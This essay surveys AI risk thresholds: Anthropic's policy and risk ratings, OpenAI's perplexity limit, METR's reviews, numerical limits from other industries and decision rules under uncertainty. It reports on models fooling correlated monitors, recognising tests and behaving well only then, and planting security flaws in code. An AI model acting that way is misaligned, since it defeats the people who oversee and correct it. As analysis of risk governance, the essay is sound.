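Anthropic's threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, is hard to measure because the company has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without automation, which nobody can observe. Its policy gives the example of a year in which companies use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

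The policy also lets Anthropic act on a forecast, because the threshold is met if the company either observes or expects the doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. Acting on a forecast gives the company more time to prepare than waiting to observe the ability, but outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations, as they could by repeating a test.

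Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released on February 24, 2026, changed what happens after a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, though it has made some commitments that apply if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

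Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If careful companies paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. With this argument, Anthropic replaces a fixed commitment with another forecast, about how competitors would respond to a pause. The forecast may be right, but a company that would lose business by pausing has an obvious interest in believing it.

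The change makes lead times more important. Under the old rule, a company whose safeguards were late would have had to stop until they were ready. Under the new one, it may decide to continue, so the main protection is to start work on safeguards early. Anthropic can still choose to stop. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause in general release is narrower than a pause in development, and a company can end a voluntary pause at any time.

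Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. Revising a threshold is sensible if new evidence changes the estimate of the risk, but a company under pressure could also raise one because a model is about to cross it. Publishing the forecast behind each threshold would make it easier to tell which of these reasons led to a change.

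### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested comparing models by a single measurement. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

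log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

This is the average log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, which correspond to a probability of about 50%.

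Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI with Pachocki, called for limits on how intelligent AI may become and for requiring safeguards before each increase.

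A perplexity limit is more precise than a threshold such as "significant help", but it depends on an even harder forecast of which dangerous abilities will appear at which score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted where on the scale each ability would fall. The window from 0.70 to 0.68 is a new prediction of this kind, and no track record supports it.

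The scores also depend on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so they are hard to compare across companies. Pachocki had acknowledged this, along with three other problems: perplexity is not tied to any particular dangerous ability, it doesn't reflect improvements after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but described three drawbacks of using perplexity as a limit. The most important is that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and receive rewards for doing well. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity but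 score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower perplexity than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

OpenAI's history supports this objection. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, while the models improved greatly through later stages of training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would extend a 12-month wait for some ability to about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer, especially if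 a limit pushed companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

Kaplan also objects that companies could evade the limit with almost no sacrifice by changing their training in ways that worsen the score without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this trick at once, though they could miss subtler ones.

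His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could spend the waiting period finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues worry that these unused discoveries would produce a sudden jump in capabilities if a company broke the limit or the industry relaxed it. They still support the proposal because it would provide more time and the industry could add other limits later, but they want an independent body to judge compliance.

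Besides perplexity, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the dangers, but a developer can measure the first two only late in training, when there is less time to prepare. Perplexity is available as soon as pretraining ends, and Kaplan notes that it can also forecast how strong a model will be at that point. A company could therefore use perplexity to decide when to start building safeguards, and tests of the finished model to decide whether to release it.

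## Limits on acceptable risk, in numbers and in words

A test can show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but where the threshold should be depends on how much risk is acceptable, and AI companies have rarely given a number for that. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose that they should. For example, a company might refuse to release any model that would raise the annual chance of a biological attack killing 1,000 people by more than 0.01 percentage points.

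Koessler and colleagues recommend using such limits mainly to set capability thresholds, because they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for companies to follow the limits mechanically. A company would choose its limit, trace the routes by which a model could cause the harm, and work out the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. It would also identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down. It would then mostly test for the capability, which is easier to measure than the risk.

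The forecasts of a human-caused epidemic show how this could work. By the median expert's figures, AI that enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus would add 0.95 percentage points to the risk in 2028, or 0.1 points with strong safeguards. If the limit on added risk were 0.5 points, AI with this ability would be acceptable only with the safeguards. If the limit were 0.05 points, it would be unacceptable even with them. The forecasts could easily be wrong by more than the difference between these two limits, which is a good reason to treat the result as one consideration among several.

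Numerical risk estimates can be useful even when they are unreliable. A company that sets its thresholds for hacking and biology separately may tolerate far more risk from one than from the other, and a common unit such as expected deaths would reveal the difference. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a worrying estimate is acceptable once the model is finished.

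But the company then has a reason to lower the estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors about each step toward a biological attack, from having the idea to releasing the agent. Using different assessors would make it harder for any one of them to push the overall estimate below the limit, though multiplying the probabilities of many steps can itself make that estimate too low.

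### The data behind one in a billion

Other industries have used numerical limits for decades. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. For any one member of the public, British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must generally keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Engineers call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

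By the rule of three, supporting the one-in-a-billion figure by observing planes would take 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure, or 50 years if the world's airlines fly 60 million hours a year. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to count. For example, if a plane has three independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 flight-hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

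The calculation is valid only if the systems fail independently. If a single cause can disable all three once in 10 million hours, the true rate is 100 times the limit. In 1989 an engine broke apart on a United Airlines DC-10 over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. However, investigators could trace the cause, and engineers could change the design.

Aviation has counts of small failures, a good understanding of how they combine, and designs that stay the same long enough for old data to remain useful. AI has much less of all three. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from and that researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

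Some failures of AI safeguards are common enough to count, such as a monitor missing a forbidden action. But three monitors that each miss one action in 1,000 may all miss the same action more often than once in a billion, because a trick that fools one may well fool the others. Unlike a mechanical fault such as a hydraulic leak, a human attacker or a misaligned model can also look for such tricks.

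At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, aviation and nuclear specialists met with AI companies and officials to discuss the comparison. An OECD blog post with the same title as the earlier paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, summarizes the meeting. Some participants thought that AI was too new, changeable and general for limits like aviation's. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. That is a fair reason to start choosing limits now, but early nuclear engineers could at least test pumps and valves, while an AI company that adopted aviation's number today would have no comparable way to show that it had met it.

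### Borrowing a limit and adding up the risks

Regulators also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so copying another industry's limit doesn't settle the question. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels.

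Some limits fall faster than the number of deaths rises, because people particularly dislike large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is

1 in 100,000 a year, divided by N²

This formula gives an annual limit of 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Extending it to 8 billion deaths would give a limit of about 1.6 in 10²³ a year. The Earth is less than 5 billion years old, so no record could come close to supporting such a figure. Anyone who wants a limit on the risk of human extinction will have to choose it directly instead of extending the formula.

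A limit also has to specify which risks it covers. For rocket launches, US regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged. If ten AI companies each had a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, their combined risk could reach about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 1% over a decade.

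For dangers that existed before AI, such as biological attacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit only the risk that AI adds. But if each company compares its new model with those its competitors already offer, each may conclude that its own adds almost no risk, even though together the models have added a lot. The period a limit covers also matters. A limit on harm within 12 months of release would suit annual business planning, but would not cover an attack by someone who took three years to build a weapon with the model's help.

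### The EU Code and the companies' own limits

Companies that follow the European Union's Code of Practice, published in 2025, are supposed to decide how much risk they will accept. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary. It helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can demonstrate compliance in other ways. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

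Under the Code, a company that builds one of the most powerful models must compare its estimate of each major risk with levels it has defined in advance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that these levels must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities. The company may release the model only if all of these risks are acceptable. It must also justify its approach and leave a safety margin for uncertainty and safeguard failures, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks.

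The Code doesn't require a numerical limit on the probability of harm, since a company can define its levels entirely by what a model can do. The Code should stop a company from loosening its limit the week before a release, but it lets each company choose how much risk to accept, so the limit can be loose from the start. It does place some of the burden of proof on companies, because its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) expects them to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out the risk.

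The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' 2025 policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described their thresholds almost entirely in words, and the institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Only xAI had numerical limits for its main risks. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

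Both of xAI's numbers are rates on a test, not probabilities of harm. If a model answered 1 in 20 restricted questions at random, someone who asked 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The test rate doesn't include the chance that an answer leads to an attack. As of late 2026, no leading AI company or regulator appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Methods for checking such a limit are also missing. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is still no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control.

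Specialists are unsure how firmly to apply such limits. GovAI, the OECD and Oxford University surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about risk thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| If a system exceeds one, the company should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
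| Companies may play down risks to stay below them | 1.44 |
| There should be one above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes them hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| They should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule | 0.00 |

The experts mostly wanted risk thresholds, but on average were exactly neutral about whether crossing one should automatically block a release. They were also lukewarm about the statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, which is similar to the main use that Koessler and colleagues propose. Participants from private companies averaged −0.08 on this statement, and everyone else averaged 0.70. Schuett and colleagues caution that participants were never asked whether thresholds were a good idea at all, which may have made support for them look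 stronger.

### Which estimate has to pass

Even a precise numerical limit is ambiguous if the estimate is a range. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of some catastrophe each year, and a company's analysts give a median estimate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. But the analysts are very unsure, and think their estimate is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high.

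A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, describes this kind of uncertainty. If the 95% range extends from the median by a factor of k in each direction, then

σ = ln(k) / 1.96

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. With a factor of 30, the range runs from about 1 in 3 million to 1 in 3,300. With a factor of 100, it runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. The table gives four ways to summarize each range as a number of chances in 100,000, so the limit is 10.

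| Summary | Factor of 30 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 (passes) | 1 (passes) |
| Mean | 4.5 (passes) | 16 (fails) |
| 90th percentile | 9.2 (passes) | 20 (fails) |
| 95th percentile | 17 (fails) | 48 (fails) |

The mean rises with uncertainty because an estimate that is 100 times too low understates the risk by far more than an estimate that is 100 times too high overstates it. With the median fixed, the mean reaches the limit when the uncertainty is a factor of about 67. So two teams with the same best guess can disagree about whether the risk is within the limit only because one is less sure of its guess.

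The mean is the natural choice for a limit on the probability of harm, as it was for combining a group's estimates, but it depends heavily on the part of the range the analysts know least about. With a factor of 100, about 65% of the mean comes from the 2.5% chance that the risk is above 1 in 1,000. If the analysts made that tail slightly thinner, the company might meet the limit.

A rule based on the mean therefore rewards overconfidence. A company could pass by claiming a range of a factor of 30 when its evidence supports only a factor of 100. The rule also rewards real research, since a study that narrowed the range from a factor of 100 to 30 without changing the median would turn a failure into a pass. A rule based on the median has neither effect, because the width of the range doesn't change the result.

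The rule must also specify whether the company has to show that the risk is below the limit or the regulator has to show that it is above. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the median estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100. If the company had to be 95% confident that the risk was below the limit, its median estimate would have to be below about 1 in 480,000. If a regulator instead had to be 95% confident that the risk was above the limit before it could act, the median would have to be above about 1 in 210. The median at which the model becomes unacceptable therefore differs by a factor of more than 2,000 between the two cases.

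Koessler and colleagues favor a larger safety margin when the harm is larger or harder to reverse, which would put more of the burden on companies when the potential harm is catastrophic. Using two limits, as British nuclear regulators do, would also make it less important exactly how the estimates are summarized. With limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, a company whose estimate was 1 in 100,000 could go ahead but would have to keep reducing the risk. But a range extending a factor of 30 in each direction from that estimate would cross both limits, so someone would still have to decide which estimate to use.

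### What Anthropic meant by "low"

Companies that avoid numbers face the same problems, though less visibly. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from models it had as of July 15 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists, notes that this was up from "very low".

Anthropic's earlier reports help explain the word. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) contains the first of these ratings. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a more capable model, Mythos Preview, in April.

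| Date | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "Low" |

"Low" was therefore one step above "very low" on a scale. In April the risk had risen without reaching the next step, and Anthropic had to add a clause to say so. The boundary between the two levels was also unclear, and Anthropic acknowledged in August that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

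The rating also concerned a different event from most forecasts of AI catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues assessed the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that "substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes". In February, Anthropic gave the examples of a model planting security flaws or manipulating decisions while writing much of the code at an AI company or in a government. The disaster might come much later. To compare this rating with a limit on deaths per year, a regulator would also have to estimate how often such sabotage would end in catastrophe.

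Anthropic supported its August rating with eight claims. One was that its models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Others were that the misalignment it knew about would cause little expected harm, and that it was "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general. It also argued that its safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm. The safeguards included software that monitors what models do inside the company, restricted computing environments and code reviews.

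The claim about hidden misalignment rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. Anthropic thought each supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they supported "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the four are largely independent. Suppose the odds that a model is misaligned start even, and each kind of evidence halves them. If the four are independent, the probability falls to about 6%. If they all share the same blind spot and so count only once, it falls to about 33%.

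In its list of limitations, Anthropic says that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, both the current tests and the experience with earlier models could be falsely reassuring. Anthropic also warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

### METR's review

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tended to agree that the risk was low. They did so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards were good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

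The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of the conclusions changed. After seeing examples that the public version left out, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several serious lapses that even the public version disclosed, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behavior.

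The reason for a low risk rating affects how long it stays valid. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, a 30% chance that its safeguards would fail, and a 5% chance of being capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Multiplying these gives a 0.075% risk of catastrophe. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned and has the same safeguards, but has an 80% chance of being capable enough, the risk is 1.2%. A low rating that depends on weak capabilities can go out of date with the next model. The 1.2% figure is probably too low, since a more capable model would also be better at evading the safeguards.

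METR's doubts also reduce how much Anthropic's rating should reassure anyone. As a hypothetical example, suppose the company's methods would rate the risk "low" 90% of the time if it were low, and 60% of the time if it were much higher. Someone who was 80% confident that the risk was low before reading the report should be only 86% confident afterward. The same reasoning applies to any safety assessment that would probably have reached the same conclusion even if the risk were much higher.

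### What a number would have added

If Anthropic had given the risk as "0.1% to 1%" instead of "low", a regulator with a limit of 1% could have seen that the company's estimate was within that limit, and a regulator with a limit of 0.1% could have seen that it was not. Readers could have tracked the rise in risk from one report to the next, and METR could have said whether it agreed with the figure. With only the word "low", one organization could believe that the risk is 0.2% and the other that it is 2%, and both could honestly call it low.

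But a numerical band such as "0.1% to 1%" would have implied that the evidence could rule out 2%. METR's review gives no reason to believe that, and nobody has a record of similar models that would show how often such bands are right. A careful reader knows that "low" is a judgment, whereas a numerical band looks like the result of a measurement. A band also has a sharp cutoff, and a company just above it would be tempted to lower its estimate from 1.1% to 0.9%.

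The company could avoid most of this false precision by publishing a number together with the chance that its argument is wrong. For example, Anthropic might have estimated a risk of 0.3% if its argument was sound and 5% if it wasn't. With a 10% chance that the argument was unsound, the total would be about 0.8%, and with a 20% chance it would be 1.2%. Under a 1% limit, the decision would then depend mostly on how much to trust the argument, which is the question METR examined. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had already concluded that another of Anthropic's arguments, made in the company's February report, did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for the risk of AI automating research.

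For a later review of the same subject, Anthropic gave METR much more access, including to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

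## Choosing when the probability is a range

A regulator applying a limit on acceptable risk only has to decide whether a risk is too high, but a government considering a precaution has to decide whether it is worth the cost, often with only a range of probabilities to go on. In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and serious estimates of its probability run from 0.01% to 3%. A precaution would cut that probability, whatever it is, by a tenth. The government wants to minimize the total expected cost.

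If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the precaution prevents an expected loss of

0.1 × p × $100 trillion = p × $10 trillion

The break-even probability is the value of p at which this benefit equals the precaution's cost, C:

break-even probability = C / $10 trillion

If the precaution costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile when the true probability is above 0.1%. If it costs $200 billion, the probability must be above 2%. Both thresholds fall inside the range, so the government can't use the range alone to decide whether to act.

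### When the range doesn't matter

The precaution's expected benefit is $1 billion at the bottom of the probability range and $300 billion at the top. If it costs less than $1 billion, it is worth buying at every probability in the range. If it costs more than $300 billion, it is not worth buying at any of them, so a more precise probability is needed only when the cost falls between those amounts.

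Some disagreements inside the range are harmless too. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Two advisers using those figures for this decision would both recommend the $10 billion precaution, because both figures are above 0.1%, and would disagree only about the $200 billion one.

The break-even probability can itself be a range, since governments rarely know how well a precaution will work. If this precaution might cut the risk by anywhere from 2% to 20%, the break-even probability at $10 billion lies between 0.05% and 0.5%. The adviser who puts the probability at 0.38% could no longer be sure the precaution was worth buying.

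### What each rule recommends

Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for choosing when the break-even probability falls inside the range. These rules mostly lead to the same choice about the cheaper precaution but to different choices about the expensive one.

| Rule | Cost of $10 billion | Cost of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate of 0.38% | Act | Don't act |
| Single best estimate of 3% | Act | Act |
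| Worst probability for each option | Act | Act |
| Minimax regret | Act | Don't act |
| Permissive rules | Either | Either |

The simplest approach is to pick one number and use it. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) quotes the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate change: "Stick with expected value theory". An estimate of 0.38% makes the precaution worth $38 billion, and an estimate of 3% makes it worth $300 billion. The method always gives an answer, but if the precaution costs $200 billion, the answer depends entirely on which estimate the government picks.

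The worst-case rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler analyzed in 1989, scores each option at the probability that makes it look worst. It then picks the option with the best score. If E_p(f) is the expected value of option f when the probability is p, the score is

min E_p(f), over every p in the range

Both options have their highest expected loss at a probability of 3%. At that probability, the expected loss is $3 trillion for doing nothing and $2.7 trillion plus the cost of the precaution for acting. The total for acting is $2.71 trillion if the precaution costs $10 billion and $2.9 trillion if it costs $200 billion. Both totals are below $3 trillion, so the rule favors acting at either cost.

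The worst-case rule doesn't always favor precautions. Suppose the precaution would probably cut the risk by a tenth but might raise it by 1%, perhaps by driving research to less careful developers. The worst expected loss from acting is then $3.04 trillion even at the lower cost, so the rule favors doing nothing. Anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that restrictions on AI might increase the danger can't use this rule to defend those restrictions.

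A milder version, the Hurwicz rule, averages each option's worst and best scores, using weights the decision maker chooses. At $200 billion, it favors acting only if the worst score gets at least two-thirds of the weight.

Minimax regret, which economists usually credit to the statistician Leonard Savage, is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret across the range of probabilities is smallest. An option's regret at a given probability is how much worse it does than the best option at that probability.

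| Cost | Largest regret from acting | Largest regret from not acting |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $9 billion (if p is 0.01%) | $290 billion (if p is 3%) |
| $200 billion | $199 billion (if p is 0.01%) | $100 billion (if p is 3%) |

In this example, the rule gives the same answers as a best estimate at the midpoint of the range, about 1.5%. But its recommendation can change when someone adds an option that nobody will choose. Suppose officials also propose a $500 billion program that would cut the risk by 30%. If the probability is 3%, the program would be $400 billion better than doing nothing. The largest regret is now $400 billion for doing nothing, $300 billion for the $200 billion precaution and $497 billion for the program. The rule therefore recommends the precaution, which it didn't recommend before the program was added. Officials who wanted the precaution could get this result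 by proposing a more expensive program alongside it.

Permissive rules exclude some options but don't choose among the rest. *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) defends a rule Levi calls E-admissibility, which allows an option only if it is best at some probability in the range. Doing nothing is best below the break-even probability and acting is best above it, so the rule allows both when the range extends to either side of that point. The statistician Peter Walley's rule, maximality, excludes an option only if another option is better at every probability in the range.

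With only two options, the two permissive rules allow the same choices, but they can differ when there is a compromise. Suppose the government could also spend $120 billion on a weaker version of the $200 billion precaution that cuts the risk by 5%. Doing nothing is better than the compromise at any probability below 2.4%, and the full precaution is better at any probability above 1.6%, so the compromise is never best. Levi's rule therefore excludes it. Walley's rule allows it, because neither alternative beats it across the whole range. Levi's rule seems preferable here, because no probability the government takes seriously could justify choosing the compromise.

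Levi also lets people apply a further test to the remaining options, such as picking the one with the best worst case. Someone who used that test would act at both costs.

### The case for not picking a number

Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, argues that the evidence sometimes justifies nothing stronger than a permissive rule, even though such a rule can look like a refusal to decide. He distinguishes people who have a precise credence but can't work out what it is from people whose credence really is a range. The first group should choose as if they had one number, and use the same number every time, but the second group has no such obligation.

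Daniel Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities supports both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. If the chance of blue is a range from zero to two-thirds, Levi's rule allows both choices and the worst-case rule requires them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some economists think people instead make these choices because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it, and some experiments find the pattern to be less common than researchers had assumed.

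Someone who has watched a coin land heads in half of 100 tosses and someone who knows nothing about a coin might both put the chance of heads at 50%. The philosopher James Joyce thinks their beliefs should reflect the difference in their evidence, and a range can do so. Defenders of precise credences answer that the difference appears when new evidence arrives, because one more toss would barely change the better-informed estimate. That is true, but it gives no reason to prefer betting on the familiar coin today.

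A precise probability can also depend on how someone writes the range. Suppose the government knows only that the probability is between 0.01% and 3%. If it spreads its belief evenly over those probabilities, the average is about 1.5%. If it writes the same range as "1 in X", with X running from 33 to 10,000, and spreads its belief evenly over X, the average probability is only 0.057%. The $10 billion precaution is worth buying on the first calculation but not on the second, even though both use the same information.

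The encyclopedia credits an argument of this form to the philosopher Jake Chandler. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) makes the related argument that rational credences should not depend on irrelevant differences in presentation, and that imprecise credences meet this requirement better than precise ones. A defender of precise credences could answer that spreading belief evenly was a mistake, and that anyone who has thought about the catastrophe will have some reason to favor part of the range. This reply is often right, but it is less convincing when there is little evidence.

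Ranges also preserve agreement that averaging can lose. Suppose one adviser gives each of two accidents a probability of one-third, another gives each two-thirds, and both think the accidents are independent. Averaging their beliefs gives each accident a probability of one-half and both together a probability of 5/18. If the accidents were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4, so the average implies that they are linked, which neither adviser believes.

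### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives the best-known argument against imprecise credences. In its example, someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 10–80% and cares only about money. They know in advance that they will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and will learn nothing about the weather in between.

| | If it rains | If it doesn't |
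|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Accepting both bets guarantees $5, so it is irrational to reject both. Nobody with a precise credence would reject both, because Bet A is attractive if the chance of rain is below 60% and Bet B is attractive if it is above 40%. But someone whose range is 10–80% can use a probability above 60% to justify rejecting Bet A and one below 40% to justify rejecting Bet B. Permissive rules therefore allow them to reject both bets.

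Elga considers three repairs to the permissive rules. People could bet as if the midpoint of their range were their credence, but then the range would make no difference to what they do. They could narrow their range to fit each choice they make, but then wearing a raincoat would make them more confident of rain. Or they could form a plan when they reject Bet A and stick to it. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money faces the same possible gains and losses from Bet B whether or not they rejected Bet A, so the earlier choice can't matter.

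The government in the invented decision could lose money in a similar way. The $200 billion precaution is worth anywhere from $1 billion to $300 billion, so a permissive rule allows the government to buy it. A new minister could then cancel it before it takes effect in return for a $50 billion refund, which the rule also allows. The government would have lost $150 billion and gained no protection. Unlike Elga's bettor, though, a government usually has reasons to stick to a plan, because companies and other countries will have relied on it.

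Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that his argument doesn't work against the worst-case rule, which gives the right answer if people think ahead. Someone who has accepted Bet A will also accept Bet B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone has an expected loss of $5 if the chance of rain is 80%. Someone who has rejected Bet A will also reject Bet B, because Bet B alone has an expected loss of $7.50 if the chance of rain is 10%. A bettor who foresees this will accept both bets, since accepting Bet A leads to a gain of $5 and rejecting it leads to no gain.

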